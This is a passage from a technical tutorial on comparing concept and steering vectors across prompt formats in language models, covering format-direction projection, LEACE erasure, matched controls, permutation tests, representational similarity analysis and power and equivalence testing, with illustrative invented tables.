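The choice of concepts to average matters more. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a vector for "calm", measured against the average of many mostly negative emotions, mostly represents the difference between positive and negative feeling. Similarly, subtracting the average of other word relations from the "antonym" vector removes whatever those relations share, even if it is part of the concept. The set of concepts should therefore be varied and the same in both formats.

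Some format effects differ between concepts, and centring does not remove them. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, changing the template moved the vectors for different concepts mostly along the same few directions. Ten directions accounted for 71–75% of the squared length of these shifts over all 1,036 concepts. The concepts that moved most were about how a response is written, such as verbosity or working backward from a goal, while "comforting versus tormenting" hardly moved. Scherbakov and colleagues attribute the shifts to changes in register, the style of language suited to a situation. However, "formality versus casualness" was among the most stable concepts, which does not fit that explanation well.

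### Projecting out format directions

When format effects lie along a few known directions, projection can remove them. Let $\mathbf{q}_1, \dots, \mathbf{q}_k$ be unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the unwanted directions. The projected vector is

$$\mathbf{u}' = \mathbf{u} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{q}_i$$

and **v** gets the same treatment. Estimated format directions usually overlap, so using them directly in this formula would remove the overlapping part more than once. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) avoids this with a QR decomposition, a standard procedure that turns a set of vectors into perpendicular unit vectors with the same span. It also computes a separate set for each layer.

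The format directions should be estimated from held-out prompts that do not involve the concept. To compare antonym vectors, for instance, one could use translation and capital-city questions in both formats. Using the antonym vectors themselves would be circular, because projecting out **u** − **v** makes any two vectors **u** and **v** identical.

A subtler version of this mistake can occur even with held-out prompts. In the running example, **u** = (1, 3, 0) and **v** = (1, 0, 3), where the first coordinate is the concept. Suppose we estimate a single format direction as the difference between the two formats' means, which gives (0, 1, −1) up to length. Projecting it out turns both vectors into (1, 1.5, 1.5). Their cosine is now 1, although the concept makes up less than a fifth of their squared length. Two vectors with no concept component, (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), would also become identical.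 Centring first avoids this problem, as does removing a separate direction for each format, measured from a common reference such as the average over several other formats.

If removing a separate direction for each format cuts each format-specific length by 90%, the vectors become (1, 0.3, 0) and (1, 0, 0.3), and their cosine rises from 0.10 to 1/1.09, or 0.92. An estimated direction with cosine *c* to the true one leaves a fraction √(1 − *c*²) of the format-specific length, so a 90% reduction requires a cosine of about 0.995. The values in the table are for the case where the estimation errors in the two formats are at right angles to the concept and to each other.

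| Cosine of estimated and true format direction | Format-specific length left, out of 3 | Cosine of the two concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 1.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 0.995 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The format directions therefore need their own split-half cosines. A modest rise after projection may mean only that the directions were poorly estimated.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested centring and projection separately and together. Projecting out directions estimated from unrelated concepts raised the steering scores of ordinary difference-of-means vectors by 0.28 to 0.36 points, and those of vectors centred on a grand mean by 0.17 to 0.19 points. Combining the two methods gave the highest scores in all three models. This suggests that each method removes something the other leaves, although the gains are in steering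 rather than cosine similarity.

### Answer-token directions

The output matrix, which holds the unembeddings, gives directions for answer tokens without any prompts. Subtracting the unembedding of "B" from that of "A" gives a direction that favours "A" over "B". Subtracting the average unembedding of typical word answers from that of the letters gives one that favours answering with a letter. Differences are preferable to single unembeddings because adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change the output probabilities. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight just before the output matrix, so the directions need to include those weights.

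These directions are most useful in late layers. A vector from an early layer can point in a quite different direction and still be turned into a preference for a letter by later layers. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a layer 10 vector that induced backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The vector had no significant positive projection onto the unembeddings of words associated with backtracking. Boosts to such words could explain the effects of vectors from later layers, but those vectors were less effective at steering. A low projection onto the unembeddings in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that a vector contains no answer information.

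For early layers, one can instead remove a direction estimated from hidden states. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) computes an answer direction by subtracting the mean hidden state for "False" answers from the mean for "True" answers, then removes it from a vector representing the difference between two instructions. The paper notes that this removes only one linear direction and that other forms of answer information can remain.

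### Linear concept erasure

Removing one estimated direction doesn't always make the format undetectable, because a new classifier may find it along another. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out the direction it uses. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which solves the problem in one step. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean vector. Making the mean vectors of the formats equal is therefore enough to prevent linear classifiers from detecting the format.

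LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change to the hidden states. It whitens them, projects out the directions associated with the label and reverses the whitening. For two formats, with **δ** the difference between their means, **m** the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the formula becomes

$$r(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{m})}{\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}}\;\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

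Plain projection uses the same formula without the two Σ⁻¹ terms. Both methods subtract a multiple of **δ**, but in LEACE the multiple depends on correlations between **δ** and other directions. For a difference-of-means vector, **m** cancels, so we can apply the formula to it directly with **m** set to zero.

Iterative nullspace projection, the older method, can cause much more damage than LEACE. To remove 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT, an early language model, LEACE eliminated 17 dimensions. The older method eliminated 360, and a classifier could still recover some of the labels. Methods that provide the same guarantee can also differ in their side effects. Erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with a method that ignores correlations between features.

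A guarantee that no linear classifier can detect the format is of limited use for comparing concept vectors. Subtracting each format's own mean from its hidden states provides this guarantee by making the format means equal, but it leaves a difference-of-means vector unchanged because the same mean cancels in the subtraction. A format probe can therefore perform at chance even when the interaction is large and the cosine is low. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the probe is at chance by construction on the prompts used to fit the eraser. Only new prompts can test whether the erasure generalises.

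The cosine after erasure also depends on the erasure method. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) developed a variant that erases one label while leaving the covariance with another unchanged. They proved that refitting a linear classifier without regularisation gives identical predictions for all projections that remove the same directions. These projections still change the remaining directions differently, so they can give different cosines from the same remaining information. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* uses plain projection for steering vectors on the grounds that LEACE is optimal for a distribution of hidden states, while the task is to edit a single vector. That argument also applies to concept vectors. It is sensible to use plain projection for the main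 result and LEACE to check whether it holds up.

### Over-removal

Removing a format direction also removes part of the concept vector unless the two are at right angles. Removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the concept vector removes a quarter of that vector's squared length, since 0.5² = 0.25. Removing four such directions, all at right angles to each other, would remove the concept vector completely.

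The final cosine may not reveal that part of the concept was lost. In the running example, reducing the concept's squared length from 1 to 0.75 and the format-specific lengths to 0.3 gives a cosine of 0.75/0.84, or 0.89, compared with 0.92 when the concept is intact. Removing the whole concept would make the cosine zero, and one might wrongly conclude that the formats never shared it.

Unbalanced prompts are a common reason that removing an estimated format direction also removes part of the concept. For example, if 80% of the multiple-choice prompts used to estimate the direction express the concept and 20% of the open-ended prompts do, the difference between the format means includes 0.6 times the concept vector. If the true format difference is orthogonal to the concept vector and equal in length, the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.51 with the concept vector, and removing it removes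 about 26% of the concept vector's squared length.

He et al. studied the same problem in medical images. They wanted to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube while preserving information about pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat with such a tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so erasing the tube label with LEACE made pneumothorax harder to predict. They instead compared images with and without a tube separately among patients with pneumothorax and patients without it, and erased only those differences. This recovered most of the loss in linear prediction of pneumothorax.

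The equivalent for concept vectors is to compute the format difference separately for prompts with and without a concept, then average the two. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* does this with the instruction difference, computing it separately for true and false answers before averaging. Removing both differences instead of their average would make the two concept vectors identical if the differences come from the concept under study, because their span contains **u** − **v**. The eraser from He and colleagues removes both, which is appropriate for hiding a label but not for measuring a cosine.

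### When the format label and the concept label coincide

Over-removal is most severe when every concept has its own format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* used data like this, with 250 questions for each kind of reasoning, each kind from a different dataset. The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0 (four options), the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge (four options), and the abductive ones from αNLI (two options). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. An identical probe for the source dataset was necessarily also 100% accurate, because the two sets of labels grouped the questions identically.

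The study then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, to predict the hidden states from the dataset, number of options and response length. After it subtracted these predictions from the hidden states, a new probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The study concludes that task format explains the entire separation.

That conclusion goes further than the regression supports. Regressing out the dataset makes the mean hidden state almost the same for all three datasets, and therefore for all three kinds of reasoning. The theorem behind LEACE implies that a linear probe must then perform close to chance, even if the model represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. The study warns about this loss of real signal and proposes regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but leaves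 that to future work.

When the study compared only the two datasets with four options, the probe remained almost perfectly accurate, so the number of options cannot account for the whole separation. Vocabulary, subject matter or the kind of reasoning could each account for the rest. Perfect probe accuracy in this design is therefore not evidence of separate representations for different kinds of reasoning. Testing for such representations would require all three kinds in the same format, or each kind in several formats.

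### Control removals

Removing any direction changes a vector, so a rise in the cosine needs to be compared with a control. The usual control removes a random direction, but on average a random direction holds only 1/*d* of a vector's squared length, which is 0.024% in 4,096 dimensions. Removing it barely changes the cosine, and practically any direction derived from the data will have a larger effect.

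In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tested 472 combinations of concept and model. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation between prompts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio between the two effects was about 2,550, but Henry declined to treat it as an effect size because, for purely arithmetical reasons, it rose almost in proportion to the model's number of dimensions.

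Random directions are a better control for adding a vector than for removing one. Adding any vector of a given length changes the hidden state by the same amount, but the change from removing a direction depends on how much of that direction the hidden state already contained. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random directions as a control for addition. It compares steering along a direction for declining to answer with steering along random directions of the same length, whose cosines with the real one were about 0 ± 0.02. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the weakness of its random control for removal. The random subspace had as many dimensions as the real one but held far less of the hidden states, and the study did not run a control that held as much of them as the real subspace did.

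One solution is to rescale the random removal. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) subtracted random directions from the hidden states, matching the length removed along the real direction at each token. Removing the real direction had an effect of 15.2 percentage points, compared with an average of −1.9 for 20 random ones. Rescaling works for measuring behaviour but not for comparing two concept vectors, because subtracting the same long random vector from both would add a new shared component. In the running example, a random vector of length 2.7 would raise the cosine from 0.10 to about 0.48.

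A better control for the cosine is to remove other directions that hold as much of the hidden states' variance as the format components do. Random directions can hold much less variance than learned ones. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions held 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations, while random directions held 0.049% to 0.259% on average. In each set, the learned direction held more than any of 500 random ones.

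Drawing directions from the covariance of the hidden states closes most of this gap. Such a direction holds about $1/d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of the variance on average, where $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective dimension. With an effective dimension of 50, that is 2%, about 80 times as much as a random direction holds in 4,096 dimensions. The control then takes four steps:

1. Measure the share of variance that each format direction holds in held-out hidden states.
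2. Draw many directions from the covariance within formats, so that they don't point along the difference between formats, and keep those with a similar share. If too few qualify, combine the leading principal directions instead.
3. Remove the same number of these directions from both concept vectors and recompute the cosine.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the resulting cosines with the one obtained by removing the format directions.

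Another option is to use directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions from hidden states. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) used 20 randomly chosen dictionary directions for each direction it studied, because ordinary random directions are nearly orthogonal to the region where hidden states lie. Dictionary directions still need to be matched for variance, because hidden states vary much more along some than others.

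### Recomputing the null and the ceiling, and what to report

Projection changes both reference points for the cosine. In an earlier example, ten of 4,096 directions held 45% of the variance, so the effective dimension was 49 and chance cosines had a standard deviation of 0.14. Removing those ten directions raises the effective dimension to 4,086 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.016. A cosine of 0.10 is then more than six standard deviations above chance, up from less than one.

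Projection usually lowers the ceiling because it removes much of the signal and very little of the noise. Suppose that sampling error adds 1 to the squared length of each vector in the running example. Before projection, the true squared length is 10, so the reliability is 10/11, or 0.91. After projection, the true squared length is 1.09, so the reliability is 1.09/2.09, or 0.52. The true cosine is then 0.92, but the measured cosine would be only about 0.48. A reader who didn't recompute the ceiling could wrongly conclude that the projection had partly failed.

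A published comparison should therefore include:

- The cosine before and after removal, each with its own null and ceiling.
- The number of directions removed, the prompts or tokens they came from, and their split-half cosines. Fixing the number in advance prevents anyone from adding directions until the cosine looks right.
- The share of its length that each vector retained. In the running example this is 33%, or 11% of the squared length.
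- The cosines after removing directions matched for variance.
- The accuracy of classifiers for the format and for the concept on new prompts after the removal. If the concept classifier has also become worse, the removal has probably taken part of the concept.

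## Comparing same-concept pairs with different-concept pairs

Even after centring and projection, a single cosine doesn't show whether two vectors are similar because of the concept. It is more informative to compare the cosine between vectors for the same concept in two formats with the cosines between vectors for different concepts in those formats. For example, the open-ended and multiple-choice antonym vectors might have a cosine of 0.12, while the open-ended antonym vector has cosines of about 0.02 with the multiple-choice vectors for other concepts. The formats would then seem to share something specific to antonyms, although 0.12 is low. If the other cosines were also about 0.12, there would be no evidence of this.

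Let $\mathbf{u}_i$ be the open-ended vector for concept *i* and $\mathbf{v}_j$ the multiple-choice vector for concept *j*. A simple model of their cosine is

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_j) = \gamma + s_i\,[i=j] + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where γ is common to all pairs, $s_i$ applies only to the matched pair for concept *i*, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is chance variation. Subtracting the average mismatched cosine from the average matched one removes γ, whatever its size or sign. A matched cosine of −0.20 could therefore be evidence of a shared concept if mismatched cosines averaged −0.30.

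The part common to vectors for different concepts can be large. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* built difference-of-means vectors for acknowledging each of four kinds of hint in a prompt. At a layer near the middle of each of three models, vectors for different hints had average cosines of 0.71 to 0.88. A cosine of 0.80 between vectors for the same hint extracted from two prompt formats would therefore not be evidence that they share anything specific to that hint.

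Zeng and colleagues compared the cosines between their text and image vectors only with those of random directions. Three of their concepts, happy–sad, clean–dirty and peaceful–chaotic, run from pleasant to unpleasant. A general pleasantness component could therefore account for part of these concepts' cosines in UniAR (0.47, 0.20 and 0.14). They published the vectors, so other researchers could check this by comparing the happy–sad text vector with the clean–dirty image vector.

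The mismatched pairs should come from the same two formats as the matched ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for the same dataset extracted with different prompt types have cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, with higher values for similar types. The baseline for mismatched pairs probably varies with prompt type too.

### A table for seven concepts

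The table below uses the seven concepts from Opiełka and colleagues, but the cosines are invented. Rows are vectors extracted from open-ended prompts, and columns are vectors extracted from multiple-choice prompts.

| | Antonym | Category | Cause | Synonym | Translation | Past tense | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | **0.13** | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Category | 0.02 | **0.10** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
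| Cause | 0.01 | 0.05 | **0.08** | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Synonym | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | **0.12** | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | **0.16** | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.14** | 0.08 |
| Plural | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | **0.11** |

The matched pairs, on the diagonal, have an average cosine of 0.12, while the 42 mismatched pairs average 0.02. No single threshold separates the two groups, because the matched cosine for "cause" (0.08) is lower than the mismatched cosine between "plural" and "past tense" (0.09). However, the matched cosine is the highest value in every row and column.

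The mismatched values also show which concepts are hard to tell apart. The open-ended "plural" vector's cosine similarity to its partner is only 0.02 higher than its similarity to "past tense", so most of its similarity to its partner may come from something both kinds of word ending share. Comparing "plural" only with "translation" would miss this. The set of concepts should therefore include closely related ones, and the results should include both the average gap and how much more similar each vector is to its partner than to the most similar mismatched vector.

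### Permuting the labels

If the formats shared nothing specific to individual concepts, pairing each concept with itself should give no higher similarity than any other pairing. Seven labels have only 7! = 5,040 orderings, so a permutation test can try them all. Reordering the columns doesn't change the sum of the table, so comparing the diagonal means is enough. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* (Nili, Walther and colleagues, 2020) describes this test for brain scans, with two halves of the data in place of two formats. On real scans shuffled to remove any effect, the test gave false positives about 5% of the time at a 5% threshold, as it should.

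In the example, every matched cosine is the highest in its row, so no other ordering reaches a diagonal mean of 0.12. The closest alternative swaps "past tense" and "plural" and reaches 0.109. The *p*-value is therefore 1/5,040, or about 0.0002. This test doesn't need an estimate of the effective dimension, because the table itself shows how much the cosines vary.

Three concepts are too few for the test because they have only six orderings, which makes the smallest possible *p*-value 0.17. It falls to 0.04 with four concepts and 0.008 with five. The vectors can be centred within each format before the test, because every ordering uses the same centred values. *Neural Patterns Reveal Lateral Occipital Complex Representation of Ensemble Mean Orientation* centres brain patterns from six visual conditions in this way.

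### Finding each vector's nearest partner

Another test is to find the multiple-choice vector nearest to each open-ended vector and count how often the two represent the same concept. In the example, all seven match, compared with one expected by chance. If the seven nearest vectors are all different, the probability of at least four matches by chance is 1.8%, and the probability of at least three is 8.1%.

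Perfect matching is possible at such low cosines because cosines between random directions vary little in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions their standard deviation is 0.016, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.022. A gap of 0.10 between same-concept and different-concept cosines is 4.5 times as large. If concept vectors otherwise varied like random directions, only about three in 1,000 would have the wrong nearest partner, even with 1,000 concepts. Real vectors vary mostly along fewer directions, so they would produce more errors.

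Neuroscientists often work with equally low correlations. In *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity*, brain patterns for the same stimulus in separate scanning runs had an average correlation of 0.10 in one region, compared with 0.04 for different stimuli. In a second region, the averages were 0.04 for the same stimulus and −0.001 for different stimuli. The difference was statistically significant across both regions.

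### Gaps that do not come from the concept

Using the same items in both formats can create a gap between same-concept and different-concept pairs, because the resulting correlated errors raise the cosine similarities on the diagonal and leave the rest of the table unchanged.

A component common to all concepts can also create a gap if its strength varies. Nili and colleagues warn of a similar problem with brain patterns. Their version of the gap can be positive when two conditions have the same average pattern and differ only in variability.

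Suppose that the concept vectors from both formats have only one component in common, the one for "these examples follow a rule". The seven vectors in each format have cosines of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with this component, and each concept has the same value in both formats. If the vectors are otherwise orthogonal to each other, each cosine in the table is the product of two of these numbers. The matched pairs then average 0.29 and the mismatched pairs 0.24. No other pairing of the concepts gives as high a mean as the matched one, so the permutation test again gives a p-value of 1/5,040, even though none of the cosines in the table reflect anything specific to a concept.

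Nearest-partner matching reveals the problem because every open-ended vector is nearest to the same multiple-choice vector, the one with the strongest common component. Only one match in seven is therefore correct, so it is worth running both tests.

### High cosines with little specific to the emotion

In the seven-concept example, the cosines were low but the match was clear. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* found nearly the reverse in Moshi, an open speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. The study used recordings of ten speakers, with 800 clips for each emotion. It contrasted each emotion with neutral clips separately in two groups of speakers, so it compared vectors across speakers instead of across formats.

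Across the two groups, "angry" had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise". For "angry", "happy" and "surprise", the same-emotion cosine was only 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the highest cosine with another emotion, while for "sad" it was 0.58 higher.

Each direction was still most similar to its own partner, so a count of correct matches would be perfect. But the margins were small, so little of the similarity was specific to an emotion. Without the split by speaker, the "angry" and "surprise" directions came from the same speakers, and mismatched cosines were about 50% larger.

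The small leads fit most of the study's steering results. Adding the "angry" direction produced speech that a classifier scored on average as 0.33 happy and 0.18 angry. With the "surprise" direction, the scores were 0.46 for happy and 0.14 for surprise. The "sad" direction worked well, scoring 0.65 for sad. "Happy" is an exception because it had the smallest lead but still worked fairly well, scoring 0.48 for happy. Adding the direction common to the three emotions may produce speech that the classifier scores as happy.

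Removing the common direction did not fully solve the problem. With half of it removed, the "angry" score rose to 0.29 and exceeded the "happy" score. With all of it removed, the "angry" score fell to 0.02, and the cosine between the "angry" and "happy" directions went from 0.69 to −0.56.

The hidden states contain information that distinguishes these emotions. Linear probes could separate "angry", "happy" and "surprise" with 66% accuracy at layer 8 and 68% at layer 24, compared with 33% for guessing. If same-concept pairs are only slightly more similar than different-concept pairs, the small gap reflects a limitation of the difference-of-means vectors and is not evidence that the model represents the emotions identically.

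### Representational similarity analysis

A table of concept vectors averages away the differences between prompts. Representational similarity analysis keeps them. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain, it describes a brain region or a model by how different its responses to various stimuli are from each other, and compares this pattern with the one that a hypothesis predicts. For concepts in language models, it has three steps:

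1. Compute the cosine between the activations for every pair of prompts. This gives the similarity matrix.
2. Make a design matrix of the same size, with 1 for each pair of prompts that share a concept and 0 for every other pair.
3. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two matrices, using each pair once. The result is the concept score.

For each of seven concepts, Opiełka and colleagues used 50 prompts in each of three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English. The 1,050 prompts form 550,725 pairs. They computed a concept score for every attention head and used it to select heads. They also computed a format score from a second design matrix, which marked pairs with the same question type. An earlier 2025 paper by Opiełka and colleagues had further design matrices for attributes such as language and response type.

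These scores cannot reach 1. If a share *p* of the pairs has a 1 in the design matrix and no two cosines are equal, the highest possible score is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

In the 1,050-prompt design, 14% of pairs share a concept and 56% share a question type, so the maximum score is about 0.60 for concept and 0.86 for question type. If both scores were 0.50, the concept score would be closer to its maximum.

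### How a format effect hides a concept effect

A strong format effect can lower the concept score even when both formats represent the concepts in the same way. Suppose there are two formats and seven concepts, with equal numbers of prompts, and any two prompts in the same format are more similar than any two in different formats. We can then work out the concept score from the order of the cosines.

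| | Concept score, all pairs | Concept score, pairs from different formats |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts match across formats, no format effect | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Concepts match across formats, strong format effect | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Concepts match only within each format, strong format effect | 0.15 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the format effect halves the score, even though the concept perfectly separates the pairs from different formats. In the third row, the score is above zero only because prompts within each format cluster by concept. A positive concept score over all pairs is therefore not enough to show that a concept is format-invariant, and a low score is not evidence against it.

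Such an effect can be strong. In Zeng and colleagues' data from the middle layers of UniAR, the average hidden state for happy images was 53 times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad images. A similarity matrix of these hidden states would show two blocks, one for text and one for images, even though the happy–sad vectors for text and images had a cosine of 0.47.

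Computing the score from pairs in different formats avoids the problem. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* similarly limits its analysis to certain blocks of the matrix, then fits two competing hypothesis matrices in one regression. Fitting concept and format matrices together would remove the average format effect, but it would still combine the concept effect within formats with the concept effect across formats unless the regression included an interaction between concept and format.

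Ordinary significance tests don't apply because each prompt appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) shuffles the row and column labels of one matrix together 10,000 times and recalculates the correlation each time. For a comparison across formats, the shuffle should move whole concepts, because moving single prompts would break up the clusters within a format and make the null distribution too narrow.

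*Letting the neural code speak* also uses a version of the method that doesn't need common coordinates, comparing the similarity matrix of neurons in monkey brains with matrices from image and text models. For concept vectors, this means correlating the 21 cosines among seven open-ended vectors with the 21 among seven multiple-choice vectors. A high correlation would indicate that the concepts are arranged similarly in both formats, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other and every cosine between formats is at chance. But similar vocabulary in the antonym and synonym prompts could produce the same arrangement in both formats, so this is weaker evidence of a shared concept than higher cosines for same-concept pairs than for different-concept pairs.

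### Measuring power with a planted component

If the gap is not significantly above zero, the formats may share nothing specific to the concepts, or the test may have been too weak to detect what they share. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often wrongly treat a non-significant result as evidence that an effect is absent.

Planting a known shared component measures how weak the test is:

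1. Reassign the concept labels in one format so that no vector keeps its true partner.
2. For each new pair, add the same randomly chosen vector to the hidden states of the prompts with the concept in both formats. Choose its length so that it makes up a set share of each concept vector's squared length, such as 5%.
3. Repeat the whole analysis, including extraction, any centring or projection, and the permutation test.
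4. Do this many times for several shares, and record how often the test detects the component.

The detection rate is the test's power, and 80% is a common target. A quick calculation can show in advance whether a study has any chance of reaching it. If the cosines in a table of *K* concepts vary independently with standard deviation τ, the standard error of the gap is

$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{K(K-1)}} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{K-1}}$$

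The table applies this to seven concepts.

| | Effective dimension 4,096 | Effective dimension 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a cosine, τ | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| True gap that the test detects 80% of the time | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| Upper 95% limit on the true gap if the measured gap is 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

When the components of each vector are orthogonal, the gap between the average same-concept and different-concept cosines is the average fraction of squared length that comes from a concept-specific component common to both formats. At an effective dimension of 50, the study could easily miss such a component if it made up a tenth of each vector's squared length. Using 50 concepts would lower the smallest detectable gap from 0.14 to 0.05. Whitening may also help, since Nili and colleagues found that distances that account for correlated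 noise gave substantially more powerful tests. Whitening tends to make all vectors nearly orthogonal, but this does less harm here because it affects same-concept and different-concept pairs alike.

### Testing for equivalence

A statistical test can show that a gap is smaller than the smallest one of interest, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but it can't confirm that the gap is exactly zero. The usual procedure, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes, sets an upper and a lower margin, then tests the hypothesis that the true gap is above the upper margin and the hypothesis that it is below the lower one. Rejecting both supports the conclusion that the gap is negligible.

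To claim that a shared component is absent, it is enough to show that the gap is below the upper margin. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the measured gap is 0.01. Neither study in the table above would find this gap significantly different from zero. At an effective dimension of 4,096, the upper limit on the gap is 0.02, which is low enough to conclude that any component specific to the concepts is below the margin. At an effective dimension of 50, the upper limit is 0.10, so the result is inconclusive.

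Researchers need to set the margin before they see the result. Medicine has established values for some measures, such as 9 mm on a 100 mm back pain scale, the change at which patients report feeling slightly better. Concept vectors have no such standard. One option is to use the smallest shared component that noticeably changes the model's output when added alone. The margin should probably be well below 0.15, because in Gao and colleagues' study, a component with 15.4% of a steering vector's squared length kept nearly all of the vector's effect on the answer letters.

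Someone who doubts a published claim of a shared component can set the margin by a different rule. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication study of electrical brain stimulation, set its margin at the correlation that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. An effect below that margin could still exist, but the original study was too small to detect it reliably.

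## Testing whether a vector from one format works in another

A transfer test applies a vector or classifier made in one prompt format to prompts in another. It measures the effect directly, which is usually what matters to someone who wants to use a vector. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, and they can change a model's output in the same way despite a low cosine, or differently despite a high one.

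### Why direction and effect can differ

If later layers use only the first coordinate of the hidden state, adding (1, 1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, −1, 0), because both raise that coordinate by 1, even though the two vectors are orthogonal. Similar vectors can also have opposite effects. The cosine between (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) is 0.98, but if later layers use only the second coordinate, one vector raises it and the other lowers it.

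More generally, let *a* and *b* be the cosines of two vectors with the direction that later layers use. The cosine between the two vectors can then lie anywhere between the two values of

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

In the first example, *a* and *b* are both 0.71, so the range is 0 to 1. If both were 0.1, the range would be −0.98 to 1, and the cosine between the vectors would be almost useless for judging whether they have the same effect.

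Later layers are also nonlinear. For example, a layer might output the larger of the second and third coordinates. Starting from (0, 0, 0), adding either (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) raises its output by 1. Adding both also raises it by only 1, which couldn't happen if the layer used a single direction. The effect of adding a vector also depends on the starting point. If the third coordinate is already 5, as it might be in another prompt format, adding (0, 1, 0) doesn't change the output.

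Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found signs that steering vectors depend heavily on the model's later processing. Nadaf multiplied vectors for simple word tasks by the output matrix to see which tokens they favoured directly. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy favoured unrelated fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Across six models, the average share of correct answers among the 50 most favoured tokens ranged from only 0.3% to 3.5%.

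Nadaf also cites 2024 work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who reported finding more than 800 nearly orthogonal steering vectors that all made a model write code. Suppose that 800 exactly orthogonal vectors of equal length worked equally well because of their components along one shared direction. Their cosines with that direction would be equal, and since the squares can add up to at most 1, each cosine would be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. In 4,096 dimensions, that is only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean for random vectors. So either such a small component is enough to change the model's behaviour, or the vectors work in several different ways. The finding shows that nearly orthogonal vectors can have the same effect, but not how often two prompt formats produce such a pair.

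### Scoring a classifier in another format

The simplest transfer test doesn't change the model's activity at all:

1. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept in open-ended prompts, or use the open-ended difference-of-means vector as the classifier's direction.
2. Apply it to multiple-choice prompts with and without the concept, built from new items.
3. Measure how well the scores rank prompts with the concept above prompts without it.
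4. Compare the result with a classifier trained on multiple-choice prompts, and with open-ended classifiers for other concepts.
5. Repeat the test with the formats swapped.

A suitable measure for the third step is the AUROC, the probability that a random prompt with the concept scores higher than a random prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy can mislead because a change of format may raise or lower every score by the same amount. If all the scores rise above the classifier's threshold, it labels every prompt as having the concept, and its accuracy drops to 50% even if its ranking is perfect. Such a shift may partly explain why Devbunova's first probe followed the prompts' layout. The share of prompts it labelled as tests doesn't show how well it ranked prompts within each format.

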